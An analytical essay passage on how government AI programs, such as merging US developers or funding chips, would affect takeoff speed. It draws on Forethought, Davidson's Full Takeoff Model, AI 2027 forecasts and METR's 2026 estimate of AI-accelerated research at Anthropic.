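That is quick for such a large reorganization, but conditions were unusually good. Both groups already belonged to Google, used its TPUs and reported to the same chief executive. Google was also putting more money and attention into language models after ChatGPT's success, so it is hard to tell how much the merger contributed. Even so, Google was moving other teams into the combined unit a year and a half later. Rival companies with different chips, landlords and investors would almost certainly need longer.

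The table combines these effects for a merger of all five developers. Each assumption is a rough guess, chosen to compare the size of the effects. Months are relative to a trend in which compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Effect | Assumption | Change in months | Lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Factor of 3.5 | +6.1 | 6.1 |
| Mixed chips and distant sites | A fifth of the rivals' compute is unusable at first | −0.8 | 5.3 |
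| Shared algorithms | 20% more efficient | +0.9 | 6.2 |
| Reorganization | No algorithmic progress for three months | −1.3 | 4.9 |
| Departures and fewer research bets | Algorithmic progress 10% slower for the rest of the year | −0.4 | 4.5 |

On these assumptions, a merger still puts the project several months ahead after a year. The extra compute comes only once, while slower algorithmic progress sets the project back further every year, so consolidation is best suited to a short race. If secrecy and bureaucracy permanently halved algorithmic progress, the project would lose 2.7 months a year and use up the initial six-month gain in a little over two years. If progress slowed by only a tenth, the gain would last more than a decade.

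### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, concludes that the effect of centralizing Western AGI development is very unclear, but probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought is also unsure how centralization would affect the speed of development. Pooled compute would help the United States, but more bureaucracy, less innovation, or Chinese attempts to interfere, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could cancel the benefit.

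The blockade is the most serious of these. In the earlier example of a war that stops 90% of new chip production, the world's compute after a year is less than half what it would have been. After about a year and a half at that rate, an American project would have lost as much compute as it gained by merging all five developers.

Some critics of Forethought's position expect a single project to be much slower than several competing companies, and consider this the best reason to have one, since it would leave more time to make AI safe. They also point out that each independent project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system. Other critics think the result depends mostly on how competently the government runs the project. The comparison above suggests that the first group is probably wrong to expect a slowdown in the first year or two, when the extra compute matters most,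 but could well be right about a longer period.

By speeding up a country's AI project, a merger could also make it easier to slow down later. Forethought argues that a larger lead would let the country pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the transfer of compute serves this purpose. But a government that had justified the merger as a race against China might find it politically difficult to stop, however large its lead.

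Much depends on China's response. Forethought expects that American centralization would prompt China to do the same, but accepts that the American lead would grow if China couldn't get enough compute. The 2026 figures suggest that it couldn't. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the AI compute sold in recent years, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. China's share by location is about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Even on the higher figure, a project that used every AI chip in China would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The five American developers together had three to six times as much.

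China could respond to a merged project more cheaply by stealing its models than by centralizing its own AI development. Stolen weights would give China the project's latest model but not the compute to develop the next one, so it would have to keep stealing. Merging would leave fewer networks to defend and bring more government help, but it would also make the models far more valuable to steal, and Forethought is unsure which matters more. It sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though it says it lacks expertise here. If it is right, security is a weak reason to merge them.

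Forethought's strongest objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's failures and must sell their best models to stay in business. A single project would have neither check, and would work closely with one president. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At recent rates of progress, those models would be about eleven months behind. This would limit the leader's power, but it would also give away more time than merging all five developers would gain.

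Forethought argues that rising training costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, disputing some people's view that they make a single project inevitable. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. In 2026, the market supports at least two large independent developers. In September, 龙 put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion.

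An international project would avoid provoking China if China took part. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers AGI development by a group of governments, and a Forethought note tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable. Including China would add little compute, since all of China's chips amount to only about 14% of America's. An international project could also be slow. The 35 countries behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034.

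Forethought mentions an option between one project and several, in which a central project would do only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. If the five developers each contributed only the compute they would have used for their own final runs, the joint run could be about 3.5 times as large as OpenAI's alone. The companies would keep their customers, their staff and most of their experiments, but they would have to reveal how they train their models, which is the knowledge they guard most closely.

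## State spending in compute-driven takeoff models

Merging AI companies and publicly funding new chips both enlarge the biggest training run. Several models forecast the effects of such an increase by assuming that the tasks AI can do depend on effective compute. The most detailed takeoff model is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023. It has no separate role for governments, so users have to enter a state program as a change in spending.

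### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that could do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train, and AI that could do 20% of the tasks would take 10³², four orders of magnitude less. Better algorithms, better chips and more spending on the largest training run all help to close the gap between these two milestones. He divides spending into the world's supply of chips, which public money could increase, and the share of those chips that the largest run uses, which consolidation could increase.

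The next table gives best guesses from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, converted to annual multiples. These guesses apply after companies and governments have recognized AI's potential, and exclude any help from AI itself.

| Component | Annual growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run's share of world compute | 2.1 times | About 10% |
| World supply of chips | 1.25 times | Spending of 10% of world GDP a year |
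| Chip performance per dollar | 1.26 times at first, then faster | Physical limits |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.36 times | Physical limits |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 4.5 times | |

The total growth rate is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy says the largest training run's share triples every year, but the growth rate it gives amounts to a doubling, and only a doubling is consistent with the total.

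A run would reach the limit of 10% of a year's compute if, for example, it used 30% of the world's compute for four months. The ceiling on chip spending is based on wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI did the work of human brains, the world might spend a similar share on renting chips. Davidson lowers this to 10% because AI systems have other costs and their work might be cheaper. Together, the two limits would let a single run cost about 1% of world GDP. Parts of the full report still use a 30% spending ceiling, which would let a run cost 3%.

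Once the largest run's share stops growing, effective compute grows by only about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the rising share supplies one of the four orders of magnitude, the other components take almost eight years to supply the remaining three. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raises this estimate to about 12 years.

AI's own contribution then cuts it to five. As AI takes over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so research and the economy both grow faster. If AI did half of all tasks, for example, GDP would rise between twofold and eightfold under Davidson's equations, depending on how much the remaining human work limited output. The same share of a larger GDP also buys more chips.

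Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Another published version, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years. After allowing for things the model leaves out, Davidson estimates a median of three years and a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than 20. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but far too steep to ski down.

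### What Davidson assumes about governments

In Davidson's model, investment accelerates when decision-makers "wake up," which he assumes happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. These decision-makers include militaries, the governments of powerful countries, and the leaders of large technology companies. The model doesn't explain why anyone invests, or distinguish public money from private.

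Government action enters these models' estimates mainly through historical examples. To estimate how fast the world could expand chip production, Davidson looked at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, and by up to 2.2 in the United States. He also considered TSMC's revenue growth and the two to five years it takes to build a chip plant. He settled on a factor of 1.25 a year because chips are much more complicated to produce than munitions and manufacturers can't convert ordinary factories to make them. A factor below 1.1 or above 1.5 would surprise him.

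He estimated that spending on chip research would grow 19% a year after the wake-up, based on American research spending during the Cold War. Defense research spending grew about 16% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research spending grew about 43% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base.

These growth rates are meant to describe a world that is expanding chip production about as fast as it can. The best guess therefore already includes some of the effect of a mobilization, so adding a large state program on top would count part of that effect twice.

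### How much spending changes the length of takeoff

Davidson tested each assumption by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. Neither spending growth nor the spending ceiling is among the seven assumptions he considers most important for takeoff speed. The most important is the compute needed for full automation, followed by the size of the gap. The others concern how well research responds to more effort, how easily AI can automate research, and how far longer thinking by AI can replace a larger training run.

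The spending ceiling matters little because the simulations usually reach full automation before spending gets that high. Spending growth matters more, but it is only one of several sources of growth in effective compute. The table below applies Davidson's growth rates to the simple calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution. It starts from a gap of four orders of magnitude and allows the largest run's share to grow tenfold.

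| Change in assumptions | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 years |
| Chip supply grows 1.1 times a year | 8.6 years |
| Chip supply grows 1.5 times a year | 6.3 years |
| Largest run's share can't grow | 10 years |
| Largest run's share can grow a hundredfold | 5.5 years |
| Gap of two orders of magnitude | 2.8 years |
| Gap of eight orders of magnitude | 17.5 years |

Takeoff is about a quarter shorter with the fastest plausible growth in chip supply than with the slowest. How far existing chips can be concentrated on one run has a larger effect, and the size of the gap has the largest effect by far. In the 7.5-year case, the share of GDP spent on chips would rise about fourfold, so the 10% ceiling would slow takeoff only if that share started above roughly 2.4%.

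Spending also helps explain why takeoff speed depends so much on the compute needed for full automation. If AI is easy to develop, it will pass the 20% milestone while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. A company or government could then get much of the way to full automation just by using more of them. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

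Spending matters less as takeoff proceeds because AI itself contributes more. Davidson calculates that AI contributes more than rising human investment to algorithms and chip design once it has automated about 25% of tasks, and to the supply of chips once it has automated about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat. A tenfold jump in compute would save less time late in takeoff than at the start, because effective compute would already be growing much faster.

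### Cotra's cap and Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with biological systems such as the human brain. She assumed spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of US GDP, then grow 3% a year with the economy. That cap is a little above NASA's share of GDP in 1966, but it applies to a single training run, not to all AI spending.

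At her growth rates, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross if spending were still rising toward the cap, and 15 years if it had already reached the cap. A government that raised spending to the cap before AI passed the 20% milestone would therefore get advanced AI sooner but could make takeoff four years longer.

Davidson's median year for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than the median he gets from Cotra's framework. He attributes about two years of the difference to replacing Cotra's cautious spending path with one that grows faster and goes much higher, about six to AI's help with research and economic growth, and the rest to other changes.

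Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model derives investment from the choices of an imaginary planner instead of assuming a growth rate for it. The planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize people's long-run welfare. Since full automation would make people much richer, the planner gives up a lot of consumption to reach it sooner. Under the default settings, the planner invests trillions of dollars a year almost immediately, far more than companies spent in 2025. Adjustment costs, which make investment less productive when it rises quickly, keep the planner from raising investment even faster.

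In a model where a planner already invests the best amount, a government program can't improve on the plan. It can help only if private investors would invest less than the planner, perhaps because they doubt that AI will work or expect rivals to copy their research. The government could then make up part of the difference. A race between countries is harder to represent, since a government that wants to be first may spend more than is best for the world.

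| Model | What determines spending | Ceiling | How to enter a state program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1% of US GDP for one run | Move to the cap early, or raise it |
| Full Takeoff Model | Fixed growth rates after the wake-up | 10% of world GDP for all chips | Add chips, give one run a larger share, or raise the ceiling |
| GATE | A planner maximizes long-run welfare | No fixed share of GDP | Assume that private investment is too low and public money fills part of the gap |

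### Why the timing of a jump matters

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and AI passes the 20% milestone at the start of 2029. If completing takeoff requires four more orders of magnitude, it lasts until 2033. Now suppose a government increases spending on the largest run tenfold, either in January 2027 or in January 2030, and spending keeps growing from the higher level.

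The table gives the dates first with no limit on spending, then with spending capped at 100 times the level it would have reached by the start of 2029 without the jump. Rising spending provides half of the annual growth in both cases, but in the second case only until it reaches the cap.

| Tenfold jump | No ceiling | Length | With a ceiling | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 to 2033 | 4 years | 2029 to 2033 | 4 years |
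| January 2027 | 2028 to 2032 | 4 years | 2028 to 2033 | 5 years |
| January 2030 | 2029 to 2032 | 3 years | 2029 to 2033 | 4 years |

Without a ceiling, both jumps bring full automation forward to 2032. The 2030 jump shortens takeoff to three years because it comes between the milestones. The 2027 jump also brings forward the 20% milestone, so the length of takeoff stays the same. A jump in mid-2028, half an order of magnitude before the 20% milestone, would shorten takeoff to three and a half years.

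With the ceiling, neither jump changes the date of full automation, but the early jump lengthens takeoff by a year because it uses up room for growth.

The jump in spending also has to last. If a government paid for one enormous run and then stopped, AI in the Full Takeoff Model could still do the tasks it had learned, since that ability depends on the largest run so far. But later progress would stall until ordinary training runs caught up. The program would bring full automation forward only if that run was large enough to achieve it, or if the resulting AI sped up research in the meantime.

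In such a case, a government could easily make the purchase Davidson describes, in which one large buyer signs a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and makes the largest training run a hundred times bigger. If the gap were two orders of magnitude or less, that could take AI across it within about a year. Davidson notes that larger training runs before the 20% milestone would rule out this scenario by leaving less room for a sudden jump. But they could also bring the wake-up forward and leave less time for safety work, so he doesn't recommend them as a way to prevent it.

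*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that early spending can make takeoff faster. It measures takeoff speed as the fastest rate of progress after AI has automated more than about 90% of cognitive work. If extra money gets AI to that point sooner, researchers have found fewer of the possible algorithmic improvements, which leaves more for AI to find quickly. A bigger training cluster can also run more copies of the finished model as researchers. In one example, using up the room for more investment three times as fast before takeoff raised the maximum speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

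Those speeds are only illustrative, and according to the post, early money makes no difference if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. Its author tried faster spending growth in Davidson's model and found a change in the same direction. A commenter objected that the room for extra spending keeps growing with world chip production, so spending more now would bring takeoff closer and leave less time for that room to grow.

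The two arguments are compatible because early spending can lengthen the time from 20% to 100% automation and still make progress faster after that.

### Criticisms and replies

The Full Takeoff Model treats the economy as a fixed list of tasks that AI gradually takes over. One objection is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson replies that this took 300 years. Automating 90% of tasks might raise output per person tenfold, and that gain works out to about 1% growth a year if spread over three centuries but more than 20% a year if spread over a decade.

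Another objection is that people will invent new tasks that AI can't do. Davidson treats these as new uses of tasks that people still perform, which become more valuable in his model as AI takes over the others. He accepts that this answer is incomplete and that nobody could measure the percentage of automated tasks precisely. He also agrees that automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate, which his model ignores. Including this effect would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

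The more serious problem for a state program is that the Full Takeoff Model converts spending into chips too easily. It tracks the stock of chips separately from each year's production, but it leaves out the rise in chip prices when demand increases. Davidson explains that his dollar figures stand for numbers of chips, and that he allowed for construction times when choosing the growth rate. This is reasonable for steady growth but doesn't work for a sudden jump, because a user who entered ten times as much spending would get ten times as many chips at once. A state program should therefore be entered as the number of chips it could obtain.

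The Full Takeoff Model also leaves out the time organizations need to start using new AI. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review, disputes Davidson's suggestion that a smaller gap can stand in for these delays. It argues that progress can't keep accelerating without limit if every improvement takes a minimum time to put to use. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no customers to persuade. He still makes his final estimates about 30% longer than the model's, partly because of delays.

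Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. He estimates that a 10% larger human brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models gained as much from size, a model ten times larger would gain about 110 points, enough to go from doing few jobs to doing nearly all of them. Training it would take about 100 times as much compute, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. Language benchmarks suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude, because some benchmarks become easy for AI with far less compute than others.

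The reviewer objects that progress within one skill is poor evidence about the size of the gap, since AI has passed the best people in some fields while hardly starting in others. The reviewer also argues that several of Davidson's estimates are minimums, so he should use the highest instead of averaging them. Davidson already gives more weight to differences between tasks than to progress within one skill or to brain size, and he agrees that the comparison with brains probably makes the gap look too small. His range of one to eight orders of magnitude seems to summarize this evidence more fairly than his best guess.

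That range matters a lot to a government because a tenfold jump in compute during takeoff would cross all of a gap of one order of magnitude, but only an eighth of a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

The reviewer also doubts that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed amount. In one set of experiments, an older design called the LSTM gained less from extra compute than the transformer. According to the reviewer's formula, giving a transformer ten times as much compute improved it as much as giving an LSTM 15 times as much. If future algorithms similarly increase the gains from extra compute, a government's chips could improve AI more than Davidson's model implies.

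The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see whether it would have predicted the next ten years. That would be a useful test, though Davidson chose some of the inputs with those years in mind. The period since 2022 is a better test because he didn't have data from it.

### What the investment of 2025 and 2026 has overtaken

When Davidson wrote his report, Nvidia's data center revenue was about $10 billion a year. He gave $100 billion worth of AI chips as an example of something money couldn't buy. Nvidia now sells that much in a quarter.

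The next table compares other assumptions with recent figures from Epoch AI and the companies. The cost of the largest run is calculated from GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP, at an assumed $2–3 per H100-equivalent hour. The last row assumes a world GDP of about $120 trillion.

| Quantity | Davidson's assumption | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on AI chips | 1.25 times a year, at most about 1.5 | Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year |
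| Cost of the largest training run | $10 million in 2022, $4 billion in 2030 | About $1 billion in 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first | Doubles every 1.7 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.2 years | Doubles every 8 months |
| Room to increase the largest run's share | 3–4 orders of magnitude in 2022, 1–2 in 2030 | About 2.2 orders in 2026 |
| Annual spending, with a ceiling of 10% of world GDP | Far below the ceiling | About 0.8% |

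Spending has grown faster than Davidson thought plausible, but chip production may not have. His figure of 1.25 times a year covers chips of every kind, and much of the growth in AI chips came from wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers. In his framework, that counts mostly as a larger share for AI, not a larger supply of chips. Given how slowly TSMC's total capacity has grown, his estimate may even prove too high.

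The cost of the largest training run is about two years ahead of Davidson's projection, which implied about $200 million for 2026, but it is still far below the roughly $330 billion that Cotra's cap would allow. Companies have used most of their new chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the room for a larger run on existing chips is about what Davidson expected. A government could increase the largest run about 150-fold by directing existing chips to it, if it could overcome the technical and legal obstacles to using them together.

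Davidson also appears to place the wake-up too late, at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimated that automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over $100 billion a year. Their revenue doesn't show how much AI could readily automate, because much of its potential may be unused, but investors clearly didn't wait for trillions in revenue before investing heavily.

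Davidson also turned off, by default, the option to make up for a smaller training run by running the AI longer on each problem. The reviewer argued for turning it on, and the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has since supported that view. Davidson estimated that this option could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. A state with many chips could therefore gain more from running AI than his default settings suggest.

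The faster trend reduces the value of a state program. At the current pace of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 3.4 years, even if it didn't help with its own development. A tenfold jump in compute would save about ten months. It would save two and a half years at the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Davidson expected once the largest training run's share of compute stopped growing. If chip shortages slowed the trend to that pace, the jump would again save years, but the government would have much more trouble getting the chips.

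## State spending when AI automates AI research

Extra compute saves less time when algorithms improve faster, and AI systems may soon make them improve much faster. Better algorithms produce AI that is better at research, and that AI then finds further improvements. Developers can use a new algorithm in their next model almost immediately, while a new chip design takes years to reach volume production. AI could therefore advance a long way on existing chips, a scenario researchers call a software-driven intelligence explosion.

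Skeptics expect a shortage of compute to slow this loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *AI 2027* counters that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. In support, Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. A government that buys more chips would speed up takeoff if experiments are holding research back, but it would add little if good judgment can replace most experiments.

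### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures takeoff from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence, an interval that starts and ends later than Davidson's. A superhuman coder can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the first one arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases training compute afterward. Their median estimate for the length of takeoff is about a year.

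The forecast depends on the research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in five. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people alone would need, then shorten that time using a multiplier that rises as AI improves.

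| Milestone | Median date | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | |

These numbers rely heavily on intuition, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

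A superhuman coder might write code about 100 times faster, but it speeds up research only fivefold because people still choose the experiments, which still take time to run. Most of the gain comes from using chips better. The AI finds bugs before an experiment starts, designs smaller experiments and stops failing ones early. The company can also quickly move its chips to the most urgent project.

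The superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25 would also be higher with more compute. One method of estimating it starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress 40% as fast, and those with a thirtieth, 22% as fast. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so the shortage of compute removes more than three quarters of the gain. Adding 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best, raises this method's estimate to 26, after a deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI share.

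The 40% figure is a guess based on little evidence. Six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll, and their median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because work on the most advanced models needs more compute.

Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its compute for experiments by late 2027 and only about 5% to run its AI researchers, which is enough for some 200,000 copies. In AI 2027, then, research labor is plentiful, and experiments use about seven times as much compute as the researchers do.

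Even a very high multiplier speeds up overall AI progress by only about half as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent progress to growth in training compute, which faster research doesn't change. If algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast, or 5 times if training compute stops growing. If the split is instead based on recent growth rates, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, overall progress is about 4.7 times as fast.

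Larger training runs matter less to takeoff speed once AI does the research. Without AI's help, a government that doubled the growth rate of training compute would make overall progress 50% faster. If AI already made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same doubling would make overall progress only 9% faster. Compute for experiments could matter much more, because it helps determine how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

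### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single model of timelines and takeoff. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the AI Futures Model, superintelligence arrives around mid-2031. Its timelines are fast because AI first automates coding completely, then surpasses people in research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

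METR's alternative model has eight parameters and needs neither development. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. These results assume that compute keeps growing at its current rate. If private investment faltered, a government could affect the outcome just by maintaining that growth.

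### When extra compute speeds up research

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common one for AI research is:

**Research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Here compute means the chips available for experiments, and labor includes both people and AI. The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose a project's experiment compute rises 2.5-fold, the consolidation factor in AI 2027's August plan, while its labor stays the same.

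If σ is below 1 and labor is abundant, researchers have more good ideas than they have compute to test. Research effort rises in proportion to compute, so a 2.5-fold increase in compute raises it 2.5-fold. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weights, research effort grows by a factor of the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. If σ is very high, labor can do nearly everything that compute does. If compute supplies a tenth of the total effort, for example, 2.5 times as much compute raises the total by only 15%.

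The table applies these results to the nine months between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. It assumes research speed rises in proportion to research effort.

| How labor and compute combine | Research speed | Months to superintelligence | Months if the chips take three months to put to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra compute | 1 | 9 | 9 |
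| Abundant labor, cannot replace compute | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas with equal weights | 1.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Labor easily replaces compute | 1.15 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

AI researchers also run on chips, so a project could use some of its new compute to run more of them. If experiment compute and labor both rose 2.5-fold, research effort would rise 2.5-fold whatever the value of σ. Research speed would probably rise less, because when many researchers work in parallel, they hinder one another or repeat work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many AI researchers would only triple the speed of research. At that rate, 2.5 times as many would speed up research by about a third.

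The same function helps determine whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters summarize the returns to research with *r*, the number of times software improves twofold for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If labor easily replaces compute, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If the function is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights on labor and compute, *r* has to exceed 2, because better AI adds labor but not compute. If labor can't replace compute, progress accelerates only if new improvements get easier to find as algorithms advance. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

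Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is 4. They report that Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, used 2 in 2022 and had lowered his estimate to 1.2 by 2025. Even so, Davidson gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal progress, or three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute, into one year.

If *r* is 1.2 and the weights are equal, a fixed stock of chips can't sustain an explosion, and algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. State spending would then have a lasting effect on takeoff speed. But Davidson's estimate of 1.2 may already account for some of the compute shortage, in which case requiring *r* to exceed 2 is too strict.

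Much of the disagreement over *r* is about how to measure improvements in algorithms. Davidson mostly looks at how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more weight to abilities that the old algorithm might not have reached with any amount of compute. Their argument is plausible, but such gains are much harder to measure.

### Studies of labor and compute

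Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to labor over this period. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by changing their ratio of compute to labor by more than 1%, the two are substitutes.

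Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which means labor replaces compute easily. But results from experiments on a small model may not hold for a much larger one, so they also measured compute by how many experiments it could run at nearly the size of the company's biggest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive relative to labor, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means labor can't replace these experiments at all.

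The second version is more convincing in one respect, because adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer if the simpler version were correct. However, it depends more on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. By the estimate discussed earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic's research compute in 2025 was worth more than ten times their final training runs. The definitions differ somewhat, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-zero elasticity could be badly wrong if the ratio rose over time.

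An elasticity of 1 is a common compromise, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, assumed for scientists and compute. Newer theoretical work adds other possible shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training, and also considers human labor and data. If a government relieved a shortage of chips, a shortage of human labor or data could still limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it can't show how much new chips would help.

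Researchers' estimates suggest that better judgment can replace some compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments alone accounted for 3.25 times. The answers assume the same chips in both cases, but researchers may overestimate how much their best colleagues' success depends on skill.

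Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same argument to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law. Under that law, if AI can't speed up a step that takes 10% of the time, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. They reply that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each run of the process would achieve more. That works only while much better experiments remain to be found. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more doubtful. They expect the need for compute and data to push *r* to 1 or below soon after an explosion begins, limiting the gain in software efficiency to less than tenfold.

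### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic has provided the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

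METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. In August, Anthropic had publicly described a slightly smaller effect, saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.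 The two figures are practically the same, given how uncertain both are.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. With equal Cobb-Douglas weights, algorithmic progress scales with the square root of researchers' labor, so that labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about tenfold because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

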